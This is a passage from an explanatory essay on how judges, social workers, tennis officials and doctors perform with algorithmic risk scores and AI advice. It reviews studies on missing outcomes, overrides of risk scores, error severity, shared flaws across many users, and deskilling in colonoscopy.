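| Neither releases | 15 | Unknown |

The judge's failure rate is 7 in 70, or 10 percent. If the researcher uses only the known outcomes, the score's rate is 4 in 55, or about 7 percent, so the score seems better at choosing whom to release. But its real rate also depends on the 15 people whom only the score would release. The judge jailed them, so the court's records don't show whether they would have offended. If the judge jailed them because of threats they made in court, and 8 of them would have offended, the score's rate is 12 in 70, or 17 percent. If only 1 would have offended, it is 5 in 70, or 7 percent.

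Whether a decision counts as an error also depends on its purpose. A score usually predicts one event, such as a new arrest, but a judge passing sentence may also consider punishment and mercy. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, yet a judge may see youth as a reason for leniency. If she is lenient despite a high score and the defendant reoffends, her decision would count as underreliance in the earlier table of outcomes, even though she may have known the risk and accepted it.

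### The Dane County trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, addressed the problem of missing outcomes by showing judges a risk tool's output in a random half of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues, describes it as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge either imposes cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses the defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

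Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report results for 1,891 cases. They count two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone whom police then arrest again, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only the first kind is visible in the records, but random assignment lets them estimate how much the frequency of the second changes.

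Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the tool, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who then stay out of trouble, and with the tool, to 580. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, so the judge must have imposed cash bail on about 20 more of them with the tool. This difference is enough to compare the judge's decisions with and without the tool, even though nobody can identify those 20 people or count all such mistakes. The method assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so it could fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved.

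Ben-Michael and colleagues also counted how often the judge and the recommendation agreed.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54%) | 543 (57%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (16%) | 173 (18%) |
| Judge more lenient | 195 (21%) | 162 (17%) |
| Judge harsher | 89 (9%) | 70 (7%) |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when the judge could not see it and about 76 percent when the judge could. The judge still imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases, so the tool mostly changed which defendants got it. Decisions did not detectably improve, as neither kind of mistake became significantly more or less common.

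No group in the trial had bail decided by the recommendation alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that following it every time could have had, given the missing outcomes. Following it every time would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. Whether it would have been worse overall depends on how we weigh the two kinds of mistake. For new arrests, the judge alone was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which was better, and the recommendation wasn't clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

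The recommendation called for cash bail in 36 percent of cases, far more often than the judge imposed it. Only about a quarter of defendants were arrested for a new crime, so a harsher rule will tend to produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people by risk quite well. The trial tested the recommendation with the cut-off officials had set, and a more lenient one might have done better. The results are also provisional because they cover about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that the trial involved only one judge.

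### Judges who override the score

A fairer way to test a judge's predictions is to compare her decisions with those a risk score would produce if it were used to release the same share of defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes this comparison in a large mid-Atlantic city where the law lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. A judge who overrides the tool because she prefers to release more people does no worse on this test unless the people she releases miss court or offend more often than the same number chosen by the tool.

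The researchers filled in the missing outcomes by comparing judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone whose score is below a given level, and others release fewer. By following the trend from strict judges to lenient ones, they estimated how often defendants would have missed court or reoffended if a judge had released everyone below that level.

By this estimate, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent of the average rate. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by overriding the algorithm at random. These findings are compatible with the Dane County results, where the researchers compared the judge with a recommendation that was much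 harsher than she was.

The few judges who did better overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their advantage seems to come from private information, which a person must have and use well to improve on a machine. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

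The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in other cases, but the people they released did not behave detectably better. Information about a defendant beyond what the score uses therefore helps only if the judge knows which of it matters.

These findings assume that the trend from strict to lenient judges continues beyond the most lenient one, though Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several other methods. They also assume that judges pursue only the aims the law allows. A judge who cares about something else, such as keeping parents with their children, would look like a poor predictor. But the results were similar when the researchers looked at missed court dates and new crimes separately, and at groups defined by race, age and type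 of charge, so differences in aims probably don't explain most of the gap.

Judges can also follow a recommendation out of self-interest. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain as the vote approached, then returned to their usual behavior afterward. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests changed little. Closer agreement with a tool may therefore reflect fear of bad publicity more than a better assessment of the defendant.

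### The same score, different treatment

A change in Kentucky separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Judges there already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail, but only for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how decisions changed for these defendants and for those with high scores. She also compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off for a recommendation.

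Judges became considerably more lenient towards the defendants covered by the recommendation, although they had learned nothing new about anyone's risk. In a later version of the paper, Albright estimates that lenient decisions increased by 30 to 40 percent for cases near the cut-off, revised from 50 percent in the 2024 draft. She suggests that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if they followed it and the defendant then committed a violent crime.

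In the 2024 draft, the recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded to it less. Such a gap can appear even if every judge treats both races alike.

Suppose two counties each have 1,000 defendants, and judges in both are lenient in 30 percent of cases, regardless of race. In the first county 100 defendants are Black, in the second 500 are, and the rest are white. If the recommendation raises leniency to 45 percent for both groups in the first county but only 35 percent in the second, the combined rate rises from 30 percent for both groups to about 41 percent for white defendants and 37 percent for Black defendants. Albright notes that an earlier study of sentencing also found judges more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score.

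*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines the use of risk scores in sentencing. After courts introduced the scores, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. But judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggested that they had other aims. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

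This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than the bail study in the mid-Atlantic city, because a sentencing judge may legitimately have several aims. If she gives a young man a short sentence despite his high score, the tool may fail to reduce crime because the score was only one of the things she considered. Having several aims could also explain some unequal treatment, but it wouldn't justify treating people differently by race.

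### When the score itself is wrong

Child protection agencies face a similar problem with missing outcomes. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. If she doesn't, the agency may never learn what was happening in the home.

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving the workers who screen calls about suspected child abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20 for each call. The score reflected the predicted chance that a child would enter foster care or that someone would report the family again. If the foster care score was 18 or higher, the software labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

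De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made on 11,802 calls.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Score shown as 11 to 15, but should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a score shown as 11 to 15 | About 30% |

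Workers followed the score less often when it was wrong. For calls that should have carried the "mandatory" label, they were about equally likely to investigate whatever score they saw, even when the fault had lowered it by more than 12 points. They still took the tool into account. After the tool arrived, the share of these calls they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent.

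This result is more encouraging than the mammogram experiments, where wrong suggestions often misled experienced readers. But it doesn't show that the workers recognised the faulty scores. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's correct records, both of which would usually agree better with the right score than with the wrong one. A worker who gave some weight to the account, the records and the displayed score would produce the same pattern without suspecting a fault. Also, "wrong" here means different from what the model should have shown, so the study doesn't show how workers respond when the model runs perfectly and still misjudges a family.

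Investigators' later decisions give some support to the workers' choices. Among investigated calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, more than half of those that should have scored higher led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Selective labels limit this evidence too, because nobody visited the families the workers screened out.

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' access to the original records and their experience of screening calls without a score. New staff who have always had a score might rely on it more. In a follow-up study, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were much smaller when workers used the tool than they would have been under the algorithm alone, but hadn't changed from the period before the tool.

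### A trial that followed the children

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. They investigated about 30 percent of the reports. For a random half of families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and didn't use the new allegation. It predicted the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, which ranged from less than 0.5 percent for a score of 1 to 48 percent for a score of 20.

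The researchers linked 4,681 children to hospital records from across the state. This largely avoids selective labels, because a hospital records a broken arm whether or not the agency investigated the family. (It misses harm that never leads to a hospital visit.)

Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, a result just short of statistical significance. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant. That drop is about a tenth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't. The share of children with the most extreme harm fell by 60 percent, from 1.5 percent to about 0.6 percent, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Visits with a confirmed diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare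 to show a clear change.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than the corresponding children in the control group. When they did investigate, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of children, up from 6 percent. The investigators normally didn't know the scores, so the tool is unlikely to have made them search harder.

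Grimon and Mills think the score improved decisions, even though workers didn't follow it, by saving them the effort of piecing together a family's history so they could concentrate on what had changed. The score predicted how much danger a child was in, but the team had to judge how much an investigation would help. A high score can therefore be a poor reason for another investigation. Of the children with the highest score, 30 percent had already had one in the past year, and one more might have added little.

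The meeting notes offer some support for this explanation. With the tool, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the researchers chose the word lists themselves, and a mention of custody doesn't show that anyone thought about it more carefully. The researchers also can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, simply reminded teams to consider the family's history.

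The explanation has also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier draft reported that the tool made workers slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. The researchers later traced this to 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, and removed those children from the analysis. The main result doesn't depend on the explanation, but other agencies need to know why the tool worked before they can expect to repeat its success.

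The law did not allow a test of the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favored the score. For example, they assumed that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. Even so, workers with the tool appeared to do slightly better than the score alone, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Using the score alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, without an associated reduction in harm to those children.

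The tool also seemed to correct a racial disparity in the workers' decisions. They investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they didn't have the tool, and at similar rates when they did. But only about 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

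### Information or inconsistency

Supporters of discretion can point to Colorado and Allegheny County, where workers knew things the score left out. A caller's description of a bruise is relevant to a child's safety, and no summary of the family's past can replace it. Workers in Colorado also knew what the score was based on, so they could tell which facts it had missed. If an agency had forced them to follow the score, they could have lost much of the benefit.

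Critics can point out that two defendants with the same record may get different bail decisions because one appears before a judge who has just heard about a violent crime, or lives in a county where judges ignore the recommendation. A rule would at least treat them alike. It could still be unfair, since a score can repeat past bias in policing, but officials can examine and change a rule more easily than hundreds of private judgements.

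The evidence doesn't support one policy for both settings. The child protection workers had a current allegation that the score did not use, and in Colorado they had to persuade several colleagues. The bail judges decided alone, from a report that contained much of the information used to calculate the score. That may explain why discretion worked better in child protection, although no study has compared the two settings directly. A newer tool that could also analyse the caller's account would probably leave workers with less to add.

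Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, and restricting the discretion of the least skilled judges. To identify the least skilled, a court would need many cases from each judge and a way to estimate how the people that judge jailed would have behaved if released. Counting overrides wouldn't work, because skilled and unskilled judges overrode the tool about equally often.

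## Severity: fewer errors and worse errors

Releasing a defendant who then misses a court date is a smaller mistake than releasing one who goes on to kill, but a failure rate can count each as one failure. The same problem arises in medicine. Suppose a doctor working alone makes eleven errors in a month, ten that do little harm and one that does 50 times as much harm as each of the others. With a program's help she makes eight errors, but two of them are serious.

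| | Small errors (cost 1 each) | Large errors (cost 50 each) | All errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 10 | 1 | 11 | 60 |
| Doctor with the program | 6 | 2 | 8 | 106 |

She is more accurate with the program, but her patients are worse off. The program removed four small errors and added one large one, so it does more harm than good if missing a cancer is more than four times as bad as ordering an unnecessary blood test. The figure of 50 is invented, but any figure above four is enough to reject this program.

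### Umpires who expect to be corrected

In tennis, a shift between types of error can be measured unusually clearly, because cameras record where every ball landed. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, then showed the whole stadium where the ball had bounced, and its result replaced the official's call if the two differed. Officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so it could affect a first call only because they knew they might be challenged or remembered an earlier challenge.

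*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Before challenges began, officials wrongly called "in" about 25 percent of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and this error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points afterwards. The rate at which they wrongly called "out" balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line fell by 4.1 points. The fall could be due to chance, but the overall shift towards calling close balls "in" was statistically significant.

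The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call became more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. If an official wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally, play continues, and a successful challenge settles the point. If she wrongly calls it "out", play stops, and after a successful challenge the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. The players may dispute that decision too. Within matches, officials called more close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye had overturned an "out" call, and they shifted less in the other direction after it had overturned an "in" call. The study can't show whether this came from a wish to avoid disputes, embarrassment or ordinary learning.

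These are the raw counts for every 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line:

| | Wrongly called "in" | Wrongly called "out" |
|---|---|---|
| Before challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| First calls, with challenges available | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes left after challenges | 4.10 | 4.92 |

Officials' first calls contained fewer mistakes overall, but the adjusted fall was only 1.1 percentage points and could be due to chance. Whether those calls got better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. They got worse if a wrong "in" is more than about three and a half times as bad as a wrong "out". Challenges then corrected enough mistakes that fewer of each kind remained than before.

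A tournament that assumed its officials would make calls as before would have misjudged Hawk-Eye's value. It would have expected about 3.7 wrong "in" calls and 6.5 wrong "out" calls to remain. Almog and colleagues calculate that this forecast is too optimistic if a wrong "in" call is more than roughly four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, assuming that corrections do no harm.

Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant.

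In more serious decisions, one mistake can easily be more than four times as bad as another, so a similar shift could matter much more. A doctor whose hospital investigates missed illnesses but not unnecessary tests has a reason to order more tests, whether or not that is best for her patients. But in tennis, Hawk-Eye is nearly always right and corrects a call within seconds, while in medicine a missed cancer may not come to light for years. Almog and colleagues also point out that people may respond differently to a less reliable system, because they can reasonably dispute its answer.

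### How large the gains and losses are

The trial by Everett and colleagues is more reassuring than the invented example. The table groups the 52 cases that improved after the second opinion and the 12 that got worse by how much their scores changed. Each case could score up to four points for the final diagnosis and next steps.

| Size of change | Cases that improved | Cases that got worse |
|---|---|---|
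| 1 point | 23 | 11 |
| 2 points | 16 | 1 |
| 3 points | 5 | 0 |
| 4 points | 8 | 0 |

The gains add up to 102 points and the losses to 13. Eight cases went from no points to full marks, and very low overall scores became rarer. On this measure, the second opinion made both bad answers and the worst answers less common.

However, a physician might lose one point either for a harmless omission or for failing to order an urgent scan, and Everett and colleagues say a full assessment of safety would have to grade how severe such losses are. The trial was also small. If a study of about 150 cases finds no large loss, the true rate could still be about 2 percent, by the standard rule of dividing three by the number of cases. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 such consultations a year would see about 200 large losses.

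### Harm from what the machine leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded the potential harm of medical advice directly. They based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and added ten variants of each. For the original cases they compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. An answer contains a severe error if it recommends an action that all three rated 1 or leaves out one that all three rated 9.

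In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted the next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than even the worst model's.

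More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. These are hard to catch because a doctor reading a plan gets no warning that a test is missing. The mammogram readers had the same problem with tumours that the AI had left unmarked.

These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing, not how often patients are injured. The software that graded the answers often counted a step as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many doctors would take that step anyway.

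*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models. All six averaged at least 0.79 for harm by omission, while four scored below 0.5 for harm by commission, meaning harm from what they recommended. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and only 0.09 for commission, so a test for dangerous recommendations alone would have made it seem very safe. Opus, one of the models tested, also graded the answers, so comparisons between models warrant caution.

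Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for these cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The physicians scored better with the model, but still below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested, so underreliance can cause omissions too.

The score in that study gave a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one, and a moderate error 8 times. The researchers chose these weights because the ranking of the models stayed stable at nearby values, not because anyone had measured the harm. The score can rise because physicians made many fewer mild errors, so the improvement doesn't show that severe ones became rarer.

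### The same mistake in many places

When many doctors use one program, a flaw in it can affect all their patients. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see one patient with the same rare disease, and each doctor has an independent 5 percent chance of missing it. They will miss about 50 cases, and rarely more than 65. Now suppose they all follow a program that has a 4 percent chance of being unable to recognise the disease, and otherwise catches every case. The expected number of missed cases falls to 40, but there is a 4 percent chance that the doctors miss all 1,000.

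If each missed case does the same harm regardless of the others, the program is still the better choice. It may be the worse choice if the harm grows faster than the number of cases, as it could when untreated patients spread an infectious disease. Once someone notices a shared flaw, it is easier to fix than 1,000 separate habits, because the manufacturer only has to correct one program.

For some time, nobody noticed how often the sepsis model described earlier was wrong. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw these alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall rate of false alerts. They may have recognised many of the missed cases themselves, so the two-thirds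 figure doesn't measure how many patients went untreated.

A shared mistake can also fall mainly on one group. Sánchez describes a program that selected patients for extra care, using past spending on their health care as a measure of how ill they were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

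A hospital can reduce this risk by checking one company's model with another's. Wu and colleagues found that a model improved the final answer more when it reviewed another model's work than its own, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The gain is modest, but it suggests that different models make partly different mistakes.

### When the machine is switched off

People who rely on a program may do worse without it. If a hospital's system fails, all its doctors could perform worse on the same day. They would also be less able to catch the program's mistakes when it is working.

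The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI for detecting polyps during colonoscopies, with the AI on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked only at examinations done without the AI. Before the clinics had it, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months or so after its introduction, the rate was 22.4 percent among 648 patients examined with the AI off (a difference of 6 percentage points, 95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

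This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists were busier and their patients may have been different. The fall in detection rates remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

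On days when the AI was on, the endoscopists in the study found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent. This adds to the doubt. Loss of skill could explain it if the AI made up for only part of the loss, but so could a change in the patients.

If the loss was real, it may have been mostly in less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was about 0.06 per examination in both periods, and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be reassuring by themselves, since the confidence interval for advanced adenomas includes a fall of nearly half.

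A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
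|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the confidence interval for experienced endoscopists is consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish result. The trial also left out the smallest polyps.

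The two studies may both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without the AI again. That would make it more like a lapse in attention than a loss of skill, but it would not help a patient examined on the day the system fails. They also describe a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. Endoscopists may naturally improve over that time, which could hide a loss.

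### Detecting a change in severity

Severe errors are usually rare, so a study needs many cases to show that they have become more common. The table gives roughly how many cases are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, assuming cases are independent.

| Change to detect | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| All errors fall from 20% to 15% | 900 |
| Severe errors rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
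| Severe errors rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

Everett and colleagues planned their 225-case trial around average scores. Even the Penda trial, with more than 9,000 patients, could have missed a doubling of a rare harm. Sánchez notes that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect benefits but seldom large enough to detect harms, so weak evidence of harm doesn't show that an intervention is safe.

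Researchers can make a small study more informative by including many dangerous cases, as long as they don't treat the resulting error rate as the rate in ordinary practice. They can also record each doctor's answer before and after she sees the machine's, and have experts grade the harm of every change without knowing which answer came first. The experts then spend their time on cases where the machine's answer may have made a difference.

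The tennis results suggest a weakness in that design. Officials changed their first calls because they knew a correction might follow, so a doctor who expects a second opinion may not give the same first answer as a doctor who works alone. A study therefore also needs a randomly chosen group that works without the machine. To detect loss of skill, it should periodically test both groups unaided.

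Before they see the results, the researchers should decide how much each type of error counts. People will disagree about these weights, so a report should also give the break-even point, such as the four-to-one ratio in the example of the doctor's errors. Readers can then apply their own weights.

Grading harm takes a lot of experts' time. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing physicians with a panel of language models, which would make much larger studies practical. But the panel may overlook the same omissions as the model that gave the advice, so physicians would still need to check a sample. Even a large trial will be too small for the rarest harms. Hospitals that use the same program could pool their reports of serious errors, which would give them a better chance of noticing a flaw that occurs too rarely at any one hospital to be recognised there.
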